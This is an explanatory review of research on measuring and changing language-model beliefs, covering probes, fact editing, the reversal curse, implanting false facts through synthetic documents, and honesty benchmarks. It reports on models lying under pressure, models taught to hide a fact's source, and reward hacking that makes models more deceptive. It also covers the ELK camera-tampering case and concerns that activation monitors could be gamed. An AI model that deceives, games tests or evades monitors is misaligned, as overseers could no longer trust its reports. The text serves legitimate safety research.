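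The researchers took the text of both conversations from elsewhere and replayed it as if Gemma had written it. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness gave similar results. Text presented as fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the reversal, but the 4-billion version showed little change.

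### Revised belief, role or faulty measure

One explanation is that the conversation changed the model's belief about chakras. Another is that the model took on the role of someone who believes in them, while the information in its weights stayed available. Or the probe may always have measured something that matches the truth in short contexts, rather than belief.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, whereas a revised belief shouldn't reverse with every message. In the chakra conversation, they added an exchange where the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. The margin moved much of the way back but didn't become positive. This is weaker support for the role explanation, because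 the criticism is also a reason to revise a belief. Also, if the character counts as the believer, a change of role can be a change of belief.

The opposite-day control doesn't rule out a probe that tracks what the current speaker believes. Such a probe would pass the control, because someone playing opposite day knows the true answer and says the opposite. It would still reverse in the chakra conversation, because a sincere believer in chakras thinks the false answer is true.

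The probe read activations after the answer, so the researchers couldn't check whether those activations affected what the model wrote. But they also steered the model along a separate direction, found just before the answer, that normally pushed it towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no" on chakra questions, while its effect on consciousness questions was similar with and without the conversation. A direction that works in short contexts can therefore have a different effect in a long one.

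Follow-up questions could help distinguish a revised belief from role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) asks questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier claim. A model that believes chakras cure infections should recommend them to a sick user. But a model playing that role well would do the same, so the follow-up also has to take it out of the role, for example by asking it to write the answer key for a medical exam in the same conversation. If the key still credits chakras, that is evidence of a revised belief; otherwise, it is evidence of role-play. Researchers could also keep the role fixed and vary the quality of the evidence, which should affect a belief much more than a performance.

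To test whether the measure was faulty, they could train a new probe on true and false answers from many long conversations, including answers on each conversation's own topic, and test it on new conversations. If it still picked out the true answers about chakras, the model's activations would contain the information that the original probe no longer detected. They could then test whether the model uses that information by changing the activations along the new probe's direction and checking whether the exam key changed.

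## Changing a stored fact and testing what else changes

Researchers can also edit a model's weights to change a fact, then ask questions that depend on it in a new chat. Suppose the model uses one stored length for the Danube in many answers. If researchers change that length to 9,000 km, the model should say the Danube is longer than the Nile and allow more days for a boat trip down the Danube. It should still give the right length for the Rhine.

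*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* turned this reasoning into a set of checks. If researchers edit a model so that it accepts "A viper is a vertebrate", it should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates", which means the same, and "A viper has a brain", which follows. Its answers about whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should stay the same. The models tested had only about 100 million weights and did poorly. Their answers to paraphrases agreed less than 70% of the time, and changing one answer often changed others that had no sensible connection to it. Answers that were already wrong changed most easily. Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested edits for similar knock-on changes, which they call ripple effects.

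Either result of these tests is hard to interpret. If related answers don't change, the model may store them separately, or the edit may have attached a new reply to one sentence without changing the stored fact. If they do change, the edit may have altered each of them directly. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a second network made some of the edits, and its training rewarded it for changing paraphrases and implications correctly. Changes in related answers could therefore reflect that network's training as much as any link inside the model.

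### Facts stored in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can infer that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. They trained GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, each in 30 wordings.

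When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest model gave the exact description for 50% of names and the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0% and 0.1%. For the facts that put the name first, giving the model the description didn't make the right name more probable than a random one. Training the model on other facts in both orders didn't help.

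GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 cases in which it could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent's name and ten attempts, it could name the child in only 33% of these cases. Training to protect people's privacy may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

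Models can reverse a fact that appears in their context, so the problem lies in how training stores it. *DiffER* (2026) describes the small networks in each layer as one-way memories, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. "Tom Cruise" would then retrieve his mother's name, but her name would retrieve nothing about him. On this account, GPT-4 has a stored answer to who Tom Cruise's mother is but no answer to who her son is, although a person would treat both as the same piece of knowledge.

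*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some sentences have no valid reverse. "The Danube is a river" doesn't imply that a river is the Danube, so a training method that reversed every sentence would introduce new errors.

One remedy is to train models on facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that most facts are rare, so even the whole internet may not state them in both directions. They trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at recalling facts in reverse. The training task matters as well. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

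Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that never states the reverse. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information. A simplified version of their argument shows why this can work. Suppose a one-layer model learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the name the model reads and the rows for the name it writes, with Alice first in both. The matrices without and with the extra sentences are

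$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is the link from Bob back to Alice. Training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For the first matrix this sum is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. For the second, the sum is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ but only 2 when $x = 1$, so training creates the reverse link by itself. The full proof also assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In practice, a model with a billion weights reached 50% on reversed questions, compared with almost nothing before.

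A model that passes a reversal test might still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore blanked-out words, which lets them use text on both sides of a gap. On facts about invented celebrities that appeared in one order only, BERT-Large reversed 86.4% and Gemma 3 4B reversed 45%. If the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for, both scores fell to 0%. (The extra sentences used by Ma and colleagues also make the model predict that name.)

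The activations for a fact remained far from those for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries. However, they took the activations from the point where a model is about to write its answer, and the two questions have different answers, so the activations should differ somewhat even if both questions draw on one fact. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that models represent the same concept inconsistently when they read it as a subject and when they predict it as an object.

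### Facts tied to a style of text

Zhou and Zhang (2025) found in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* that GPT-4o could answer a question correctly in the style of an encyclopedia but get the same question wrong in the style of a story. This change of style is bigger than the rewordings Faghih and colleagues used, which kept roughly the same kind of text.

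To measure the effect, Zhou and Zhang trained models on Wikipedia articles and simple stories. They inserted 32 random strings of tokens into the articles and 32 others into the stories, 8,192 times each. They put the beginning of a string at the end of a new passage and measured how well the model completed the string. Models did well when the passage matched the style in which they had seen the string, and poorly otherwise.

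Copying half of the strings into the other style also helped with the other half, much as varied biographies of celebrities helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models with people who had only one biography each. But this took many copies. Zhou and Zhang's averages imply that a model trained with a quarter as many copies as originals would complete a 500-token string from the stories about a third of the time when the string appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With equal numbers, it would succeed about 86% of the time, compared with over 99% in a story. Training on short stretches of text that contained little besides the string worked better than copying.

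Random strings are an extreme case because a model can only recite them. It can put a fact about the Danube in its own words, which may make the fact less dependent on style.

Models can also store facts that they often fail to give in their answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training text is public, which made it possible to pick out subjects that appear in it exactly once. Probes scored 84% on facts about rare subjects, while the model's answers scored 54%. This difference was smaller in larger models. The two scores measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the model stores but fails to express.

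### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

If a model stores a fact separately for each direction and style, one way to change it everywhere is to train on widely varied text that assumes the new version. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The researchers start with several paragraphs describing a world where the fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents, producing 40,000 of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the model being changed to predict the text, as in its original training.

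The researchers compared this with two methods that need less computation. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one property of a subject with another. AlphaEdit makes single-sentence changes, so they had to break each story into many separate edits, which may have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.

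Slocum and colleagues measure depth of belief in three ways:

- Use in related tasks: they ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Resistance to challenge: they tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find errors in a text that contains the fact, or have another model argue against it for four turns.
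- Internal readings: they train a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then check whether it classes the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

Models used the false fact in related tasks after prompting or document training, but mostly not after direct editing. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the fact, while document-trained models usually defended it. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference in a smaller test on Qwen3-32B. The facts that document-trained models did not defend were mainly ones that contradict basic science. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text about it. It seems to have had two habits of answering, each tied to a kind of request, rather than one belief.

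The probe also classed most prompted claims as true, even though the models abandoned them easily. A "true" classification therefore doesn't show that a belief will last. It may partly reflect what fits the context, as in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of instructions to write them hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Consistency and clear repetition of the claim mattered more, so the models seem to have absorbed the claim regardless of how good the evidence for it was.

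The documents also spell out many of the fact's consequences. A model that gives a bakery a larger maintenance budget might be inferring the need from the oven temperature, or it might have been trained on documents that mention worn-out ovens. The same answers could therefore come from one fact or from hundreds of separately learned associations. To tell which, researchers would have to remove one consequence from every document and test whether the model still infers it.

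A fact in the context can behave much the same way if training prepares the model for it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% with no such training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

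The model did nearly as well as separately trained ones on many indirect questions, but it backed down more often when challenged. When the researchers translated its activations into text, words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared, although they did for the original model. In a second stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this may have taught it to hide where a fact came from without making it believe the fact any more deeply.

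### Changing the answer without changing the belief

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can change what a model writes without changing other signs of belief. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on wrong answers to maths problems, it wrote wrong answers to new problems, but it still gave the correct option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

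They then compared two ways of teaching the same false version of a news event, using 12 events. For one set of training answers, the instructions were to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, the instructions described a world where the false outcome had happened and what followed from it. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the resulting text. They measured how far the original belief survived with

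$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are a probe's average scores for statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated text. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $m$ is 2, and the true version still ranks well above the false one.

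Every model trained on the bare assertions stated the false outcome, but $m$ varied widely. After training on the coherent story, $m$ was below zero for most events, meaning that the false version now ranked higher. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those with a higher $m$, where the original belief survived more strongly, gave more harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on the story produced fewer such answers than training on bare assertions for 11 of the 12 events. Twelve events are too few to prove that the conflict between answer and belief causes the bad behaviour, but the results suggest that $m$ measures something real about the models.

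Bare assertions, text that states a fact in only one order or style, and edits to a single fact therefore tend to leave separate habits of answering. A fact comes closest to behaving like a single belief when the model learns it from many kinds of consistent text and it doesn't contradict too much of what the model already knows. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability the original model gave a false claim predicted well how deeply training on documents would implant it.

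### How implanted facts differ from ordinary ones

Even a successfully implanted fact may not resemble one from ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a stricter probe to separate false statements from true ones on subjects outside its training data. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe seems to have relied partly on how unusual the claims sounded. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also included models with implanted facts, including the one about cakes.

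Unrelated answers can change too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked Qwen3-14B whether various things were real before and after document training. The documents described hidden behaviours for the model to adopt, such as promoting animal welfare, and mentioned invented companies as if they existed. The model then became much more willing to accept other fictional things as real:

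| | Original model | Documents applied to the finished model | Documents applied to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrell Corporation | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |

For the last column, the researchers trained a version of the model from before its training as an assistant, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished model. This reduced the problem, which suggests that much of the damage comes from disturbing the assistant training. Putting a tag before each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, also reduced the problem but weakened the intended effect.

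Implanted beliefs can also fail to guide what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score highly without doing the task) as acceptable and useful. The model endorsed this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then rewarded it for hacking coding tests, which often makes models more deceptive and harmful in general. The document-trained models scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A real belief that hacking is acceptable might have been expected to prevent this wider misbehaviour, since telling a model the same thing during the training can do so.

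Documents linking reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences did have the expected effect. After learning to hack, the model gave more reasons based on consequences, which neither the documents nor the hacking caused alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They suggest that the amount of training data may explain the difference, since the model read about 200 million tokens of documents but had probably learned to associate hacking with bad behaviour from hundreds of billions of tokens or more in its original training. They tested one model in one setting, and whether hacking is acceptable is a value judgment, so the result may not apply to facts such as baking temperatures.

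## How to elicit a model's beliefs when answers may be constructed

Slocum and colleagues couldn't judge how deeply a model had absorbed a false fact from a direct question alone, so they used related tasks, challenges and probes. Finding out what an ordinary model believes involves the same difficulty. If a model compares the Nile and the Danube only because a user asks about them, its answer can't show what it believed beforehand, because the question helped to create the answer.

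Yamin and colleagues note that asking people for a belief can change what they do next. Researchers can ask a model each question in a new context so that no answer affects another, but a question can still shape its own answer. When a model constructs its answers, elicitation can establish at most what the model would answer across many ways of asking, and how well those answers agree.

### Honesty tests when there may be no belief

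A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) therefore measures a model's belief separately from the statement being tested. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. A judge model identifies the answer in each reply. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer.

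Among the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" rather than a lie. This is fair to the model, but it distorts the honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, was honest in 13.9%, and was evasive or had no belief in the other 73%. It therefore scored 86.9%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, although Claude was honest more than three times as often. Models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. When the researchers left out cases without a belief, this relationship weakened but didn't disappear.

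The consistency check filters out most guessing. A model that answered every yes-or-no question by coin toss would give five matching answers 1 time in 16. Its statement under pressure would contradict them in half of those cases, so it would appear to lie about 3% of the time.

However, a model can pass the check by constructing the same answer each time. Suppose a model stores the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, but writes in a travel brochure that the Danube is longer. The model would reject this claim if asked a neutral question, but if it never compared the lengths while writing, the claim is closer to carelessness than to lying. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using well-documented facts and leaving out matters of opinion. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements after removing the pressure, and its admissions matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But GPT-4o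 could have judged a statement false only when it reread it.

Researchers who train models to lie as test cases for lie detectors face the same problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys seven families of such models and adds evidence that they may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. It recommends checking whether a model uses the belief in unfamiliar tasks. Reading the chain of thought can also help, but only if the model reasons openly.

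### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | The answer reflects what guides the model's other answers | One answer | Wording, sampling or pressure shapes the answer |
| Many wordings, pooled | The effects of wording cancel out | Tens or hundreds of answers | All the wordings share a bias, or the average hides opposite answers |
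| Choices and bets | Researchers know what the model is trying to achieve | Several choices, each repeated | Caution about betting, or information in the offer, looks like a different belief |
| Inferred latent belief | One number lies behind all the answers | Many answers about hundreds of similar cases | Separate calculations produce the same pattern |
| Internal probe | The probe reads the belief and not something that goes with it | Access to activations, plus training examples | The probe finds another feature, or stops working in a new context |

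Asking for a single probability works surprisingly well for strong models. Smolin and Wilder found that this one answer captured most of what the other answers revealed. Their own method required far more answers, 8,000 per model in each domain, and they could use a case only if all 16 of its answers were in a readable form. Llama 3.1 70B met this condition in 63% of the Werewolf cases. The method also can't be applied to an isolated claim, because the formulas that link beliefs to answers have to come from many similar cases.

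### Checking stated beliefs against decisions

Economists who want honest probabilities from people often pay them for accuracy, which works if people prefer more money to less. A similar assumption is hard to justify for a model, so Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't require knowing its preferences. They used four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each. In one context the model gave the probability that a patient was ill, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

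Every model failed the first test, because its diagnoses added some information to its stated probabilities. For instance, a model's diagnoses would add information if, among patients it gave a 30% chance of illness, 40% of those it diagnosed as ill were ill but only 25% of the others were. Passing this test wouldn't be enough, because a model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would also pass.

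The second test is whether decisions change in the right direction as the stated probability $p$ rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model takes action $a$, and $d_a$ how much more valuable that action is if the patient is ill than if not. Then

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

should increase with $p$. Suppose $d_a$ is 1 for diagnosing, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for ruling the illness out. If the model takes these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when $p$ is 0.2, the sum is 0.22. If the shares are 70%, 20% and 10% when $p$ is 0.6, the sum is 0.78, as it should be for a belief that guides decisions. Since the researchers don't know the values $d_a$, they check whether any values would make the sum rise throughout. Nine of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly passed. Six were compatible with a weaker version, in which the sum may stay level, and Llama 4 Scout failed on children with fever.

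Yamin and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about a model's preferences, its stated beliefs and decisions can be tested only for these two conditions. If both hold, the data could have come from a nearly rational agent that sincerely held the stated beliefs, but also from a model that skilfully misreported its beliefs or one that constructed each probability and each decision separately from the same facts. The tests also need many cases with known outcomes, so they can validate a way of asking about kidney disease or river levels, but not an individual answer.

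### Searching for beliefs without labels

Researchers train an ordinary belief probe on statements they have labelled true or false, but they often want to use it on claims they can't label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This method needs no labels and relies instead on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

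The researchers write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

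$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both answers substantial probability. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the total is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the question as that of the models' answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. The model seemed to retain information that its answers no longer reflected.

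The main objection is that many properties besides truth satisfy the same equation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. When they tested the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the probes satisfied the equation almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

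*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions the Danube, a probe makes both terms exactly zero if it sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 when the feature is present, and does the reverse when it is absent. In practice, a probe learns whichever feature is most prominent. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

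Labels don't fully solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained ordinary probes that were about 82% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Adding the original facts and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's beliefs. They compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's "factual" direction can flip during a long conversation, so a probe that has passed these checks may still fail later.

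Contrast-consistent search also does not by itself show that a model had stored a belief before being asked. It uses activations from text that already contains the question and a proposed answer, so it could detect a verdict that the model reached only while reading that text.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model trained to predict what cameras will show. Another program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions might tamper with the cameras, and the model might "know" this even though its predicted images look fine. The problem is how to train the model to report such knowledge.

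Suppose a model predicts the images from a camera watching a gauge on the Danube, and someone plans to tape a photograph of a full river over the lens. To predict the images correctly, the model has to take the photograph into account, so it has a belief about the photograph to report. But it doesn't need to work out whether the real river will be too low for ships. If it hasn't, there is no existing answer to elicit, even though its weights might contain everything needed to produce one.

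When a model may construct its answers, one narrower aim is to elicit only what it already computes to make its predictions. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted under *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that this would achieve much of what safe deployment requires, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

For everything else, the aim could be an honest construction: an answer that uses all the relevant information guiding the model's decisions and doesn't depend on irrelevant wording. The first test by Yamin and colleagues partly checks for this, because it detects information that shows up in decisions but not in reports. The test doesn't settle how long the model should think before answering. A model might honestly answer that ships can pass, then change its answer after another page of reasoning about their draught. It didn't hold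 either answer all along, so researchers would have to specify how much reasoning the answer should reflect.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another turns the description back into activations. Training the two together favours descriptions with enough information to recover the original activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as easier to use than sparse autoencoders, whose output still needs interpreting.

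A description can help recover the activations and still contain errors. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that descriptions can include false claims and depend on which layer researchers read. It recommends checking recurring themes independently and warns that if developers reward a model for activations that produce innocent-looking descriptions, the descriptions will become less useful for finding problems.

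Constructed answers are also easy to mistake for stored ones here, because the program that writes the descriptions is itself a language model. If the activations contain only the lengths of two rivers, the program might compare them itself and write that the Nile is longer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear formula per layer to read out concepts. It was better than earlier versions at finding the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning. A tool like this might show the two lengths before any answer appears.

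These tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools in its products, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, a decoded sentence about what a model believes is best treated as a hypothesis to test by other means.

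### A worked procedure for one claim

Suppose researchers want to know what probability a model assigns to the Danube falling below a certain level at Budapest next August. They first fix the exact water level, the model version and how much reasoning to allow, and they turn off web search. They also decide how much the answers can vary before they report that the model has no stable belief. The results below are invented.

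The researchers write ten versions of the question. Some ask for a number and others offer ranges. A few ask whether the river will stay above the level, and the researchers subtract those answers from 1. They check that every version means the same thing, then ask each one in 20 new contexts. The averages for the ten versions run from 0.24 to 0.34. Within a version, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, so each average has a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.011$. If wording made no difference, ten such averages would typically span about 0.03, so wording has a real but modest effect here.

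Next, they ask the question in continued conversations and keep these results separate. If the model has already written "30%", repeating it later shows little, because it can copy the figure from its context. They also ask after a long unrelated task, and after a user has insisted without evidence that the river won't fall. If the estimate drops to 10% after the user insists, the model answers steadily in new contexts but changes its answer under pressure. A drop after a forecast of heavy rain could be a sensible update.

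The researchers then test related choices, each in a new context. In each one, a shipping company wants to hire special barges if the probability of low water is above a threshold of 10%, 20% or 50%. If the estimate is between 24% and 34%, the company should hire them at the 10% and 20% thresholds but not at 50%. A threshold of 33% would be less informative because it falls inside the range of answers. The researchers also ask for the probability of a dry summer, and the probability of low water with and without one, to see whether these figures imply a similar estimate.

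If researchers have access to the activations, they train a probe on the model's own estimates for other rivers and months, because a probe trained on the true values could correct the model's mistakes. They test the probe on negated claims and on texts in which a character holds the opposite view. Then they read the activations after a passage that mentions Budapest and August, before asking any question, and again after the question. If the probe finds an estimate before the question, they still have to rule out that the probe is combining information the model hasn't combined. To do this, they change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers and choices change too. Without access to the activations, researchers should state that they have no internal evidence.

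| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Answers and choices agree, and the model uses an estimate found before the question | An estimate formed before the question, with its range |
| Answers and choices agree, but there is no evidence of an earlier estimate | A stable estimate of 0.24 to 0.34, possibly constructed when asked |
| Answers agree within one conversation but not across new ones | An estimate that belongs to that instance |
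| Answers conflict across wordings, or choices ignore the thresholds | No stable belief |

A model can consistently give a probability of 0.5, which is different from having "no stable belief". If half the wordings of a question produced 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average would be 0.5 even though the model never gave that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis regarded coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. When answers split this way, researchers should publish both sets and the wordings that produced them.
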